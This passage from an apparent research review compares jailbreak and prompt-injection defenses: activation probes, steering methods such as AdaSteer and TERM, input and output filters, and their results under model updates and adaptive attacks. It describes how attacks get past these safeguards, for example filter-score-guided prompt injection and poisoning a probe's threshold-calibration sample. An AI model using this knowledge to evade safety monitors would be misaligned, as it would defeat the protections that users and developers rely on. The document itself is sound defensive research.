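Earlier work also found that probes can do much worse on unfamiliar attacks. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods. On familiar methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Accuracy on the missing method often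 fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. The exception was Mistral, the model with the least safety training, for which results were consistently better.

Llama-3.1-8B was a target in both studies, so the choice of model doesn't explain why transfer was good in the newer study and poor in the older one. The newer study's wrappers probably resemble one another more than the older study's attack methods, which range from character substitutions to prompts full of examples. A defender who trains on outcomes may therefore need examples of each new kind of attack, and can collect them only once the attack has started to work.

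## Do steering defenses keep their gains across attacks and models?

Steering uses the same activations as a probe but changes them to make a refusal more likely. Papers on steering defenses report that this stops most jailbreaks with little effect on harmless users. Most re-test results come from later papers that ran these defenses as baselines, so low scores should be interpreted cautiously.

### Adding a direction to the activations

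At a chosen layer, steering replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + λv

where v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and λ is the strength. To find v, researchers usually run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the difference points roughly towards refusal. A positive λ then makes refusal more likely, and a negative λ makes it less likely.

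*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that takes the direction along which the activations of harmful and harmless prompts vary most, keeps the 5% of its entries with the largest values, and adds the result to the activations at the prompt's last token.

Researchers have to compute a new vector and choose a new strength for each model. Shen and colleagues looked for the point at which each model's answers became incoherent, and set the upper limit at 0.6 for Llama-3-8B but 16 for Gemma-2-9B. A strength suited to Gemma would probably make Llama's answers incoherent.

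The choice of layer matters as much. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related defense at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The defense stopped 99% of attacks at both layer 12 and layer 32, the last layer, but the share of XSTest's harmless questions it refused rose from 1.2% at layer 12 to 98.8% at layer 32.

Even at a good layer, a fixed push towards refusal can badly impair a model on harmless tasks. In one experiment, *AlphaSteer* (2025) applied the same refusal vector to every prompt and stopped at least 99% of attacks on three models. But Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 4% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92%, and Gemma-2-9B solved none of GSM8K's school maths problems, down from 79%.

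### AdaSteer: a strength that depends on the prompt

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, tried to avoid this by calculating the strength separately for each prompt. Their formula has two vectors:

h′ = h + λᵣvᵣ + λ꜀v꜀

The rejection vector vᵣ is the average activation for harmful requests the model refused minus the average for harmful requests it answered. The compliance vector v꜀ starts from the difference between harmless and harmful requests that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues keep only the part of that difference that lies along the rejection vector, so v꜀ acts directly against vᵣ.

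AdaSteer sets each strength based on the position, p, of the prompt's activations along the relevant direction, measured relative to the harmful requests the model answered. The strength is w·p + b, within fixed limits. AdaSteer fits w and b to the strengths needed to change the model's response to sample prompts, then adjusts them on a validation set. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN's jailbreaks received an average rejection strength of 0.22 and compliance strength of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.22 for ordinary AlpacaEval instructions.

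Across seven attacks, AdaSteer raised the share of attempts stopped (100% minus the attack success rate) from 38% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 86% on Gemma-2-9B. With AdaSteer, Llama and Gemma answered a larger share of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but Qwen's share fell from 95% to 91%. General answer quality stayed close to that of the unsteered models.

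The Qwen result is less reliable than it looks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts had similar positions along Qwen's harmfulness direction, and they attribute the defense's good performance to tuning on the validation set. That set included four popular role-play jailbreaks from the same website as AIM, one of the seven test attacks, so AIM was not an entirely new kind of attack.

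### Jailbreak Antidote, attack by attack

Zhao and colleagues also tested Jailbreak Antidote. The table gives the share of jailbreak attempts stopped without the defense and with it, followed by the averages from Shen and colleagues' own paper, which used different attacks.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play template) | 57% → 92% | 92% → 88% | 6% → 6% |
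| AutoDAN | 30% → 100% | 47% → 86% | 31% → 47% |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 0% → 61% | 0% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| GCG | 60% → 94% | 88% → 100% | 90% → 98% |
| Jailbroken (encodings such as base64) | 61% → 79% | 46% → 60% | 57% → 61% |
| Multilingual | 22% → 44% | 14% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| ReNeLLM (requests hidden in code or tables) | 37% → 66% | 3% → 3% | 27% → 78% |
| Mean in the re-run | 38% → 77% | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% |
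| Mean in the original paper | 63% → 78% | 55% → 96% (Qwen-2-7B) | 55% → 78% |

(The AdaSteer paper prints 67% for the undefended Llama model on Multilingual, but its own average requires 22%.)

On Qwen2.5, the share of jailbreaks stopped ranged from 3% to 100% depending on the attack. The average still supports the original claim on Llama, where the re-run found a 62% cut in attack success rate, compared with 40% in the original. On Gemma, the re-run found only a 16% cut, compared with the 52% implied by the original figures.

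Some of the difference comes from how jailbreaks were counted. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as a jailbreak only if the judge rated it 10 out of 10, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted any answer that did not explicitly refuse. Under the second rule, a garbled reply to an encoded request counts as a successful attack, which may be why Cipher did so well against the undefended models.

Zhao and colleagues may also have steered Gemma too weakly, since three attacks succeeded exactly as often with the defense as without it. But steering seems to have disturbed Gemma's ordinary answers about as much in the re-run as in the original. Its AlpacaEval win rate against the unsteered model, where 50% means no change, was 47.3% in the re-run and 47.4% in the original. Llama and Qwen had win rates of 45.9% and 42.9% in the re-run, although Shen and colleagues reported 51.9% for Llama. Refusals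 of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by about two to three percentage points on each model.

In the original figures, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B have identical block rates under all seven defenses and with no defense. The two models are quite different, so at least one of these rows is probably a copying error.

### Two re-runs that disagree

*AlphaSteer* contains a second re-run of Jailbreak Antidote on the same three models, along with runs of two other steering defenses, Surgical and CAST. Surgical removes the part of a refusal vector that causes false refusals. CAST steers only when a prompt's activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. *AdaSteer* and *AlphaSteer* share three authors and six of their seven attacks, so their results should be close. Each cell gives the average share of attacks stopped, first in *AdaSteer* and then in *AlphaSteer*.

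| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% / 48% | 41% / 21% | 30% / 25% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77% / 77% | 70% / 47% | 42% / 44% |
| Surgical | 76% / 83% | 40% / 80% | 79% / 42% |
| CAST | 63% / 81% | 42% / 67% | 34% / 73% |

The AdaSteer paper reports that Surgical doesn't work on Qwen but works well on Gemma, while the AlphaSteer paper reports nearly the opposite. These gaps of about 40 points are much larger than AdaSteer's lead of 7 to 22 points over its best rival on each model.

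Different strength settings probably explain part of this. Surgical stopped twice as many attacks on Qwen in the AlphaSteer paper as in the AdaSteer paper, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 96% to 66%, and the share of XSTest's harmless questions it answered fell from 97% to 72%. In the AdaSteer paper, Surgical caused no extra refusals on Qwen. CAST also stopped more attacks in the AlphaSteer paper, but all three models failed every maths problem, apparently because CAST misclassified the problems as malicious.

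Strength can't fully explain why Surgical's block rates on Gemma differed so much between the two papers, though, because its AlpacaEval win rates were similar (39% and 40%). The papers also report different results for undefended models. The AIM template failed 92% of the time on Qwen in one paper and 25% in the other, although both combined it with 100 AdvBench requests and used GPT-4o as the judge. Details such as the system prompt or the judge's instructions may explain this difference.

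AlphaSteer multiplies a model's activations h by a learned matrix Δ, then scales the result and adds it back, giving h′ = h + λΔh. The matrix is trained so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. The paper reports that AlphaSteer stopped 92% to 98% of attacks, while the share of XSTest prompts answered fell by at most three percentage points and GSM8K scores by at most one. For *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), other researchers re-implemented AlphaSteer and found a worse trade-off than with their own method, as measured by accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The shortfall was largest on Qwen2.5-7B, where the AlphaSteer paper had reported 97% of attacks stopped and almost no loss of ability. This is weak evidence that AlphaSteer may reduce ability more in other set-ups.

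### TERM and its borrowed baselines

TERM changes activations without a refusal vector. As the model writes, TERM measures how widely its attention is spread over earlier tokens and compares this with the spread while the model was reading the prompt. It accumulates signs of unusually wide attention into a score C between 0 and 1, then rescales the change that one layer makes to the activations of recent tokens:

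h′ₒᵤₜ = hᵢₙ + ω(hₒᵤₜ − hᵢₙ), where ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1.

A small C barely changes the layer's contribution, while a larger one shrinks or reverses it. With β = 9, the main setting in the paper's Llama tests, the contribution reverses once C exceeds 0.11.

Dang and colleagues report that TERM stopped 97% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, 98% on Qwen2.5-7B and 89% on Gemma-2-9B, with fewer false refusals than any of its seven rivals. GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.7, 3.8 and 0.1 percentage points respectively. However, the attack results for all seven rivals match those in the AdaSteer paper. Dang and colleagues almost certainly copied them, so these results are not another re-run of AdaSteer or Jailbreak Antidote, which are among the seven.

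TERM's own results also seem to have been scored by a different rule from the copied ones. Two weakened versions of TERM stopped none of the AIM attacks on Llama, while the listed figure for no defense is 57%. The same two versions stopped 99% of the Cipher attacks, compared with 0% for no defense. Without Cipher, TERM no longer leads AdaSteer on Gemma, and both score about 88%.

The paper's tests on nine other models are more informative, because Dang and colleagues ran both the defended and undefended versions themselves.

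| Target model | Attacks stopped, without → with TERM | Harmless requests refused, without → with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 95.0% → 95.6% | 5.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.7% → 63.3% | 8.7% → 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.6% → 95.6% | 7.8% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% → 73.1% | 21.6% → 22.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.6% → 87.0% | 12.6% → 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% → 77.9% | 6.3% → 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% → 68.4% | 4.7% → 4.0% |
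| Qwen3-14B | 72.7% → 79.1% | 2.9% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% → 84.6% | 2.0% → 2.5% |

TERM's gains on the models in this table range from less than 1 to 42 percentage points, compared with 57 to 59 on the three main models. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-9B had little room to improve, but a third of attacks worked on the undefended Qwen3-8B and TERM hardly helped. Without a defense, the models in this table stopped 91% to 99% of Cipher attacks, which is further evidence that the 0% for the main models reflects a different way of scoring.

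The averages also don't show that TERM made some attacks more successful. On Qwen3-14B, 15.9% of the attack prompts stopped working when the researchers switched TERM on, but 8.6% started working.

### Steering towards other goals can weaken refusal

Developers also use steering for purposes other than safety, such as changing a model's personality or output format. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors affect jailbreaks. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them at several strengths to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their attacks were JailbreakBench's harmful requests, either plain or in one of two simple templates.

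Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the ASR by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Under the template attacks, steering towards certain traits often raised the ASR by more than 30 points. Without a template, the change was usually less than 15 points, but steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the ASR from 4% to 42%.

The researchers then compared each vector with the model's refusal direction. In five of the six models, vectors pointing away from refusal raised the ASR and those pointing towards refusal lowered it. Under one of the templates, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors, but it explained almost none in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. But one vector that pointed towards refusal, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

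If overlap were the whole cause, removing it should remove the effect. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction r (scaled to length 1):

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

This typically reduced the average change in ASR by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. Overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but a vector with no measured overlap may still be unsafe.

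Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested two steering vectors that a developer might plausibly add to a product. One made models more willing to answer harmless requests, and the other made them more likely to produce JSON, a structured data format. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but it also raised the ASR on HarmBench's undisguised requests from 2% to 38.5%. The increase is not very surprising, because the compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed.

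The JSON result is more worrying, since output format seems unrelated to safety. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON outputs from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the ASR on undisguised requests from 0% to 11.5%. Under CoP, an automated attack that rewrites the request in response to the model's answers, the ASR was 77% without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The increases under PAIR and TAP were smaller and came from only 50 requests, so some of them could be due to chance.

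Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer. They argue that steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and that once it starts to comply, it tends to continue.

### Combining steering vectors

These results matter to a developer who wants to use a safety vector together with a vector for tone or format. Suppose the safety vector is r, with strength λ, and the other vector is v, with strength m. The total push along the refusal direction is then

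λ + m(v·r)

If v points partly away from refusal, v·r is negative and adding v cancels some of the protection. With λ = 2, m = 3 and v·r = −0.5, a quarter of the push toward refusal remains. Raising λ would restore the push, but would probably also increase false refusals. Removing v's component along r makes v·r zero, but Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the side effect would remain.

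Adaptive defenses such as AdaSteer and CAST may have a further problem, because their steering depends on the model's activations. If a formatting vector has already moved those activations, a harmful prompt may look harmless and receive too little steering. A probe on the same layer could misclassify the prompt for the same reason.

Testing each vector separately is not enough. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the steered model for safety before release, and again whenever the developer changes a vector, its layer or its strength. They also tried adding harmful prompts to the data used to compute the compliance vector, which in early tests reduced the loss of safety while keeping the benefit for harmless requests.

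## What happens to a defense when the target model is replaced?

When a company replaces its target model, it has to recompute any steering vector. It may hope to keep its probe, since training a new one means collecting labelled prompts and activations again. A text filter can stay unchanged, but how much protection it adds depends on the target model.

### Probes on a model's successors

Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a distilled model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model.

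Tsatsos also measured how far the "safety direction", which runs from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor. The AUROCs in the table are for XSTest, on prompt types left out of training.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
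| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

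The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Comparing the last two columns is more relevant for a company deciding whether to retrain the probe. On XSTest, the old probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than a new probe's.

### Why a 35° rotation does so little damage

A linear probe responds only to movement along the direction set by its weights. Suppose activations had two numbers, and the probe used only the first. In the base model, the average unsafe prompt is at (1, 0) and the average safe prompt is at (0, 0). In the successor, only the unsafe average has moved, to (1, 0.7). The direction between the averages has turned by 35°, but the averages are still 1 apart along the probe's direction. If the spread of the prompts hasn't changed, the old probe works as well as before. A new probe could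 also use the second number and do slightly better, which is the pattern in the table.

Even if the averages don't move further apart, a moderate rotation costs little. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is then

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. After a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of this separation. The distilled Llama's own probe has an AUROC of 0.930, so d′ is 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35.1°, or 0.82, leaves 1.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.886. The old probe actually scored 0.897.

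On the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, compared with the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the angles. Real activations don't form such tidy clouds, so the formula is only approximate. Tsatsos also found that directions unrelated to safety, such as the one that marks whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so a large angle doesn't show that a model has lost its representation of harm.

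### Fine-tuning can do more damage

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in two common ways: quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a small set of added weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

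Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the type, while quantization caused them in only 1.9%. Harmfulness probes had large drops in 36% of tests overall. Since quantization caused so few, their rate on fine-tuned models alone must be at least 50%.

The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference from Tsatsos's results. Duan's most stable probe, with large drops in only 8% of tests, was the one trained and tested on XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos used. Duan's harmfulness probe used prompts from WildGuard's developers. Duan also tested six preset layers, while Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe.

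In Duan's tests, retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented harmfulness but in a somewhat different direction. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and using the pairs of activations to map one model's activations onto the other's. This worked for all 111 damaged probes that needed repair.

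### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

A successor starts from its base model's weights, so its activations keep roughly the same coordinates. Two models trained separately don't share a starting point, so even if both represent harmfulness, the thousandth activation in one may mean something quite different from the thousandth in the other.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. These models have the same number of layers and of activations per layer, so a probe trained on one can run unchanged on the other. The transferred probes did no better than chance. The cosine formula would predict this, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are typically about 89° apart, and a probe at that angle keeps less than 2% of the separation.

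Translating between the coordinates helps a lot. Bakker and Louizos run a fixed set of reference prompts through both models and describe each item by its angular distances to those prompts. Their probes use these distances to predict whether a model's answer is unsafe. On answers to BeaverTails prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on other models in the main test group, but only 0.630 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The last two figures are very uncertain because those newer models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts.

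Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, instead look for the rotation that best matches two models' activations on 600 ordinary, unlabelled sentences. Across 30 pairings of six models, rotated probes had a typical AUROC of 0.97 on XSTest, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the new model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, their method caught 81% of the unsafe ones, while Bakker and Louizos's method, which they re-ran, caught at most 41%. They were testing their own method against a rival, so the size of the gap needs an independent check. Still, both papers found that separately trained models represent harm in partly compatible ways.

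### The threshold can fail while the AUROC looks fine

If an update raises every prompt's score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross a fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran the same probes and thresholds on updated models. They ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a shift of only 1.3 standard deviations would produce that rise.

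Tsatsos's probes seem to have had the same problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled successors, even though their AUROC on that dataset barely changed.

Changing the dataset can matter more than changing the model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset. The rotated probes then flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, but probes trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the error did not come from moving the probe.

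If the company has kept a sample of harmless prompts that resemble its real traffic, it can fix this with little work by running them through the new model and choosing a new threshold, without labelling anything. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Mapping the new activations onto the old ones, as Duan did, was a less reliable way to restore the false positive rate. With one version of the mapping, the rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

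The stored sample has to be trustworthy, though. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten prompts score above the threshold. An attacker who adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the sample can raise the threshold above nearly every other prompt's score. When Shire and Kim tried this, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### A filter can stay the same while its benefit changes

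A filter that reads only the prompt makes the same decisions whichever target model it protects. An attack succeeds only if it passes the filter and the target model then gives a harmful answer:

ASR = P(pass) × P(harmful answer, given that the attack passed)

Suppose a filter lets through 20 of 100 attacks. Without the filter, model A answers 60 of the 100 and model B answers 10. If the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, A will answer about 12 of the 20 attacks that pass and B will answer about 2.

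The filter and the target model may also fail on the same attacks, because a subtle attack can be hard for both to recognise. Suppose target model A answers 18 of the 20 attacks that pass the filter, and target model B answers 8.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without the filter | 60% | 10% |
| ASR with the filter, unrelated mistakes | 12% | 2% |
| ASR with the filter, overlapping mistakes | 18% | 8% |

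When the filter and the models make unrelated mistakes, the filter cuts the ASR by 80% on both models. When their mistakes overlap, it cuts the ASR by 70% on A but only 20% on B. If the models instead refused all 20 attacks that passed the filter, the ASR would be zero. The share of attacks that pass the filter is therefore not enough to predict how well it will protect a new model.

Three of the nine attacks in the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues used the same fixed prompts against both Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, so we can check for overlap. In the next table, "Expected" is the share of attacks that passed multiplied by the ASR without a defense, which is the result we would see if the mistakes were unrelated.

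| Input filter and attack | Passed | Llama-3: expected → measured ASR | Vicuna: expected → measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, internet jailbreaks | 56% | 4.4% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 19.4% |
| SelfDefend (intent), internet jailbreaks | 29% | 2.2% → 2.2% | 13.6% → 5.7% |
| GuardReasoner, Bengali requests | 35% | 1.5% → 2.9% | 8.9% → 5.7% |
| WildGuard, ActorAttack | 76% | 17.2% → 15.0% | 18.0% → 14.7% |

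The clearest example is Llama Guard, which blocked the same internet jailbreaks for both models but cut the attack success rate by 21% on Llama-3 and by 59% on Vicuna. This is likely because Llama-3 already refuses the blatant requests that Llama Guard recognises, so Llama Guard misses most of the attacks that still work on Llama-3. Vicuna answers many of those blatant requests, so the filter has more successful attacks to stop. The Bengali results follow the same pattern, but only about 14 of the Bengali requests worked on the undefended Llama-3.

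Similar training could also lead a filter and its target to make the same mistakes. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that, across 20 open models, attacks transferred more easily between models with similar internal representations. Llama Guard is a fine-tuned Llama model, so it may share some weaknesses with a Llama target. However, the study covered only target models, so its finding still needs to be tested on filters.

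### From Llama-3 to Vicuna

The next table compares the average results over all nine attacks.

| Defense | Passed, Llama-3 | Passed, Vicuna | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% | 62.3% |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 28.0% | 27.4% | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| WildGuard (input) | 35.2% | 35.2% | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 59.6% | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama Guard (input) | 70.4% | 80.2% | 22.7% | 50.6% |
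| GradientCuff | 26.9% | 57.2% | 14.8% | 41.1% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 63.9% |

GuardReasoner, WildGuard and Prompt Guard let through almost the same share of attacks whichever of the two models they protected. Llama Guard let through a larger share when it protected Vicuna, but only because some attacks generate different prompts for each target. On the three sets of fixed prompts, it let through the same share for both models.

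The GuardReasoner filter cut the ASR by 43% on Llama-3 and 75% on Vicuna, so a paper that tested it only on Vicuna would report a much larger reduction than one that tested it only on Llama-3. The remaining ASR is similar on both models, mainly because X-Teaming still succeeds more than 90% of the time on each.

GradientCuff and GradSafe depend on the target model's gradients, and both did much worse on Vicuna than on Llama-3. GradSafe let through nearly everything, and the X-Teaming attack succeeded against GradientCuff 93% of the time, up from 64% on Llama-3. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to Vicuna's weaker safety training. This is plausible for GradientCuff, which looks for patterns in how the target model refuses and so has less to detect when the model rarely refuses.

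A company can move an output filter to a new target model without changing it, but the filter will then read different answers. With WildGuard checking outputs, LLM-Fuzzer's success rate was 9% on Llama-3 and 41% on Vicuna. With GuardReasoner checking outputs, it was 5% and 48%. When either filter checked inputs instead, the rate was 4% or less on both models. Vicuna answers more attacks even without a filter, but the output filters also seem to have missed a larger share of its harmful answers. This comparison is rough because LLM-Fuzzer writes new prompts for each system.

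*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a similar dependence when it trained detectors on one model's outputs and tested them on another's. The detectors transferred only partly. For example, those trained on the outputs of DistilGPT2, a small, old model, had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.82 on other models. Transfer was better between related models.

### Newer and larger target models

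Newer models are sometimes easier to jailbreak than older ones. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Shang and Wei (2025) ran four attacks on ten models, using 500 prompts per attack. Llama-2 resisted all four attacks better than Llama-3.1, and Mistral-7B's first version was slightly safer than the later ones. GPT-4 Turbo, however, was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo against three of the four attacks. A company that upgrades its target model and keeps the same filter could therefore see its attack success rate rise, even if the filter works as before.

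Shang and Wei also tested the defenses Llama Guard 3, SmoothLLM and Goal Prioritization on every model. Goal Prioritization adds instructions to the prompt that steer the model towards safer answers. The relative reduction in ASR varied greatly by attack. Goal Prioritization and SmoothLLM both kept ASR below 5% across various models for an attack that encodes its requests. But SmoothLLM made GPT-4 Turbo more vulnerable to ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests inside other tasks.

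Shang and Wei plot each defense's results for successive releases, but they report a trend only for model size. They compared the small and large versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 under each of the four attacks. Llama Guard gave a bigger relative reduction on the larger model in all eight comparisons, and Goal Prioritization in six. Size made no difference to SmoothLLM.

Larger models may follow Goal Prioritization's instructions better. Llama Guard's result is harder to explain, because the filter was the same each time and the larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to jailbreak. Shang and Wei describe using it to check answers, so the filter may recognise larger models' harmful answers more easily because they are clearer. To test this, researchers could run the filter on saved answers from both sizes of model, matched for how harmful people judged them to be.

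## Do defenses hold when the attacker adapts to them?

Most of the attacks so far weren't adapted to the defense they faced. A real attacker can watch a system refuse, change the request and try again. X-Teaming works this way, and it got past nearly every defense in the 2025 comparison even though it wasn't designed to beat any of them in particular. An attacker who also knows how a defense works and has time to work on it should do even better.

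### Twelve defenses, two of them tested on jailbreaks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

Only two of the twelve tests measured jailbreaks, both with requests from HarmBench. RPO adds text to the prompt that its designers optimised in advance against known attacks. One automated attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and another 96%. The first ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request and could see how likely the model was to produce particular words, which attackers on commercial systems often can't. The second needed access to the model's internals. The first attack also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, but that method retrains the model, so RPO is the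 only inference-time defense the study tested on jailbreaks. Neither defense can have lowered these attacks' success rates much, whatever the rates were without it.

The other ten tests used prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads while working for someone else. Most of them ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark where the model uses tools such as email and a calendar. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro as the target model. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack had up to 800 queries per scenario and, against a filter, had access to the filter's score.

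| Defense | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
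| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

(The medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. The remaining three defenses, StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel, did no better.)

The fixed attack never worked against MELON or PIGuard, but the adaptive one usually did, so testing only the fixed attack would have been badly misleading. Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack, so adaptation can't be the main reason they failed. PIGuard held up best, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it, and some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking so much.

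The filters' results are weaker evidence about jailbreaks. An injected instruction to send an email can look like routine office text, so a filter has very little to detect, whereas someone who wants help with a nerve agent has to convey that goal somehow. Filters might therefore do better against adaptive jailbreaks than these figures suggest. There is little reason to expect this of Prompt Guard, though, because it let through most of the jailbreaks in the 2025 comparison.

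Some defenses also lowered the attack's success rate more when the target model was stronger. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. But Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget would raise the rates again.

The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated attack both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. Between them, the contestants succeeded on all 29, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. People needed far more tries against MELON, however. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. Spotlighting gave no such benefit, and on four of six models a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it, perhaps because contestants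 reused prompts that had worked on the undefended version of the same task.

### Why twelve out of twelve is not a failure rate

Nasr and colleagues picked their twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and for each one they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their study therefore can't show that nearly every defense fails against a determined attacker.

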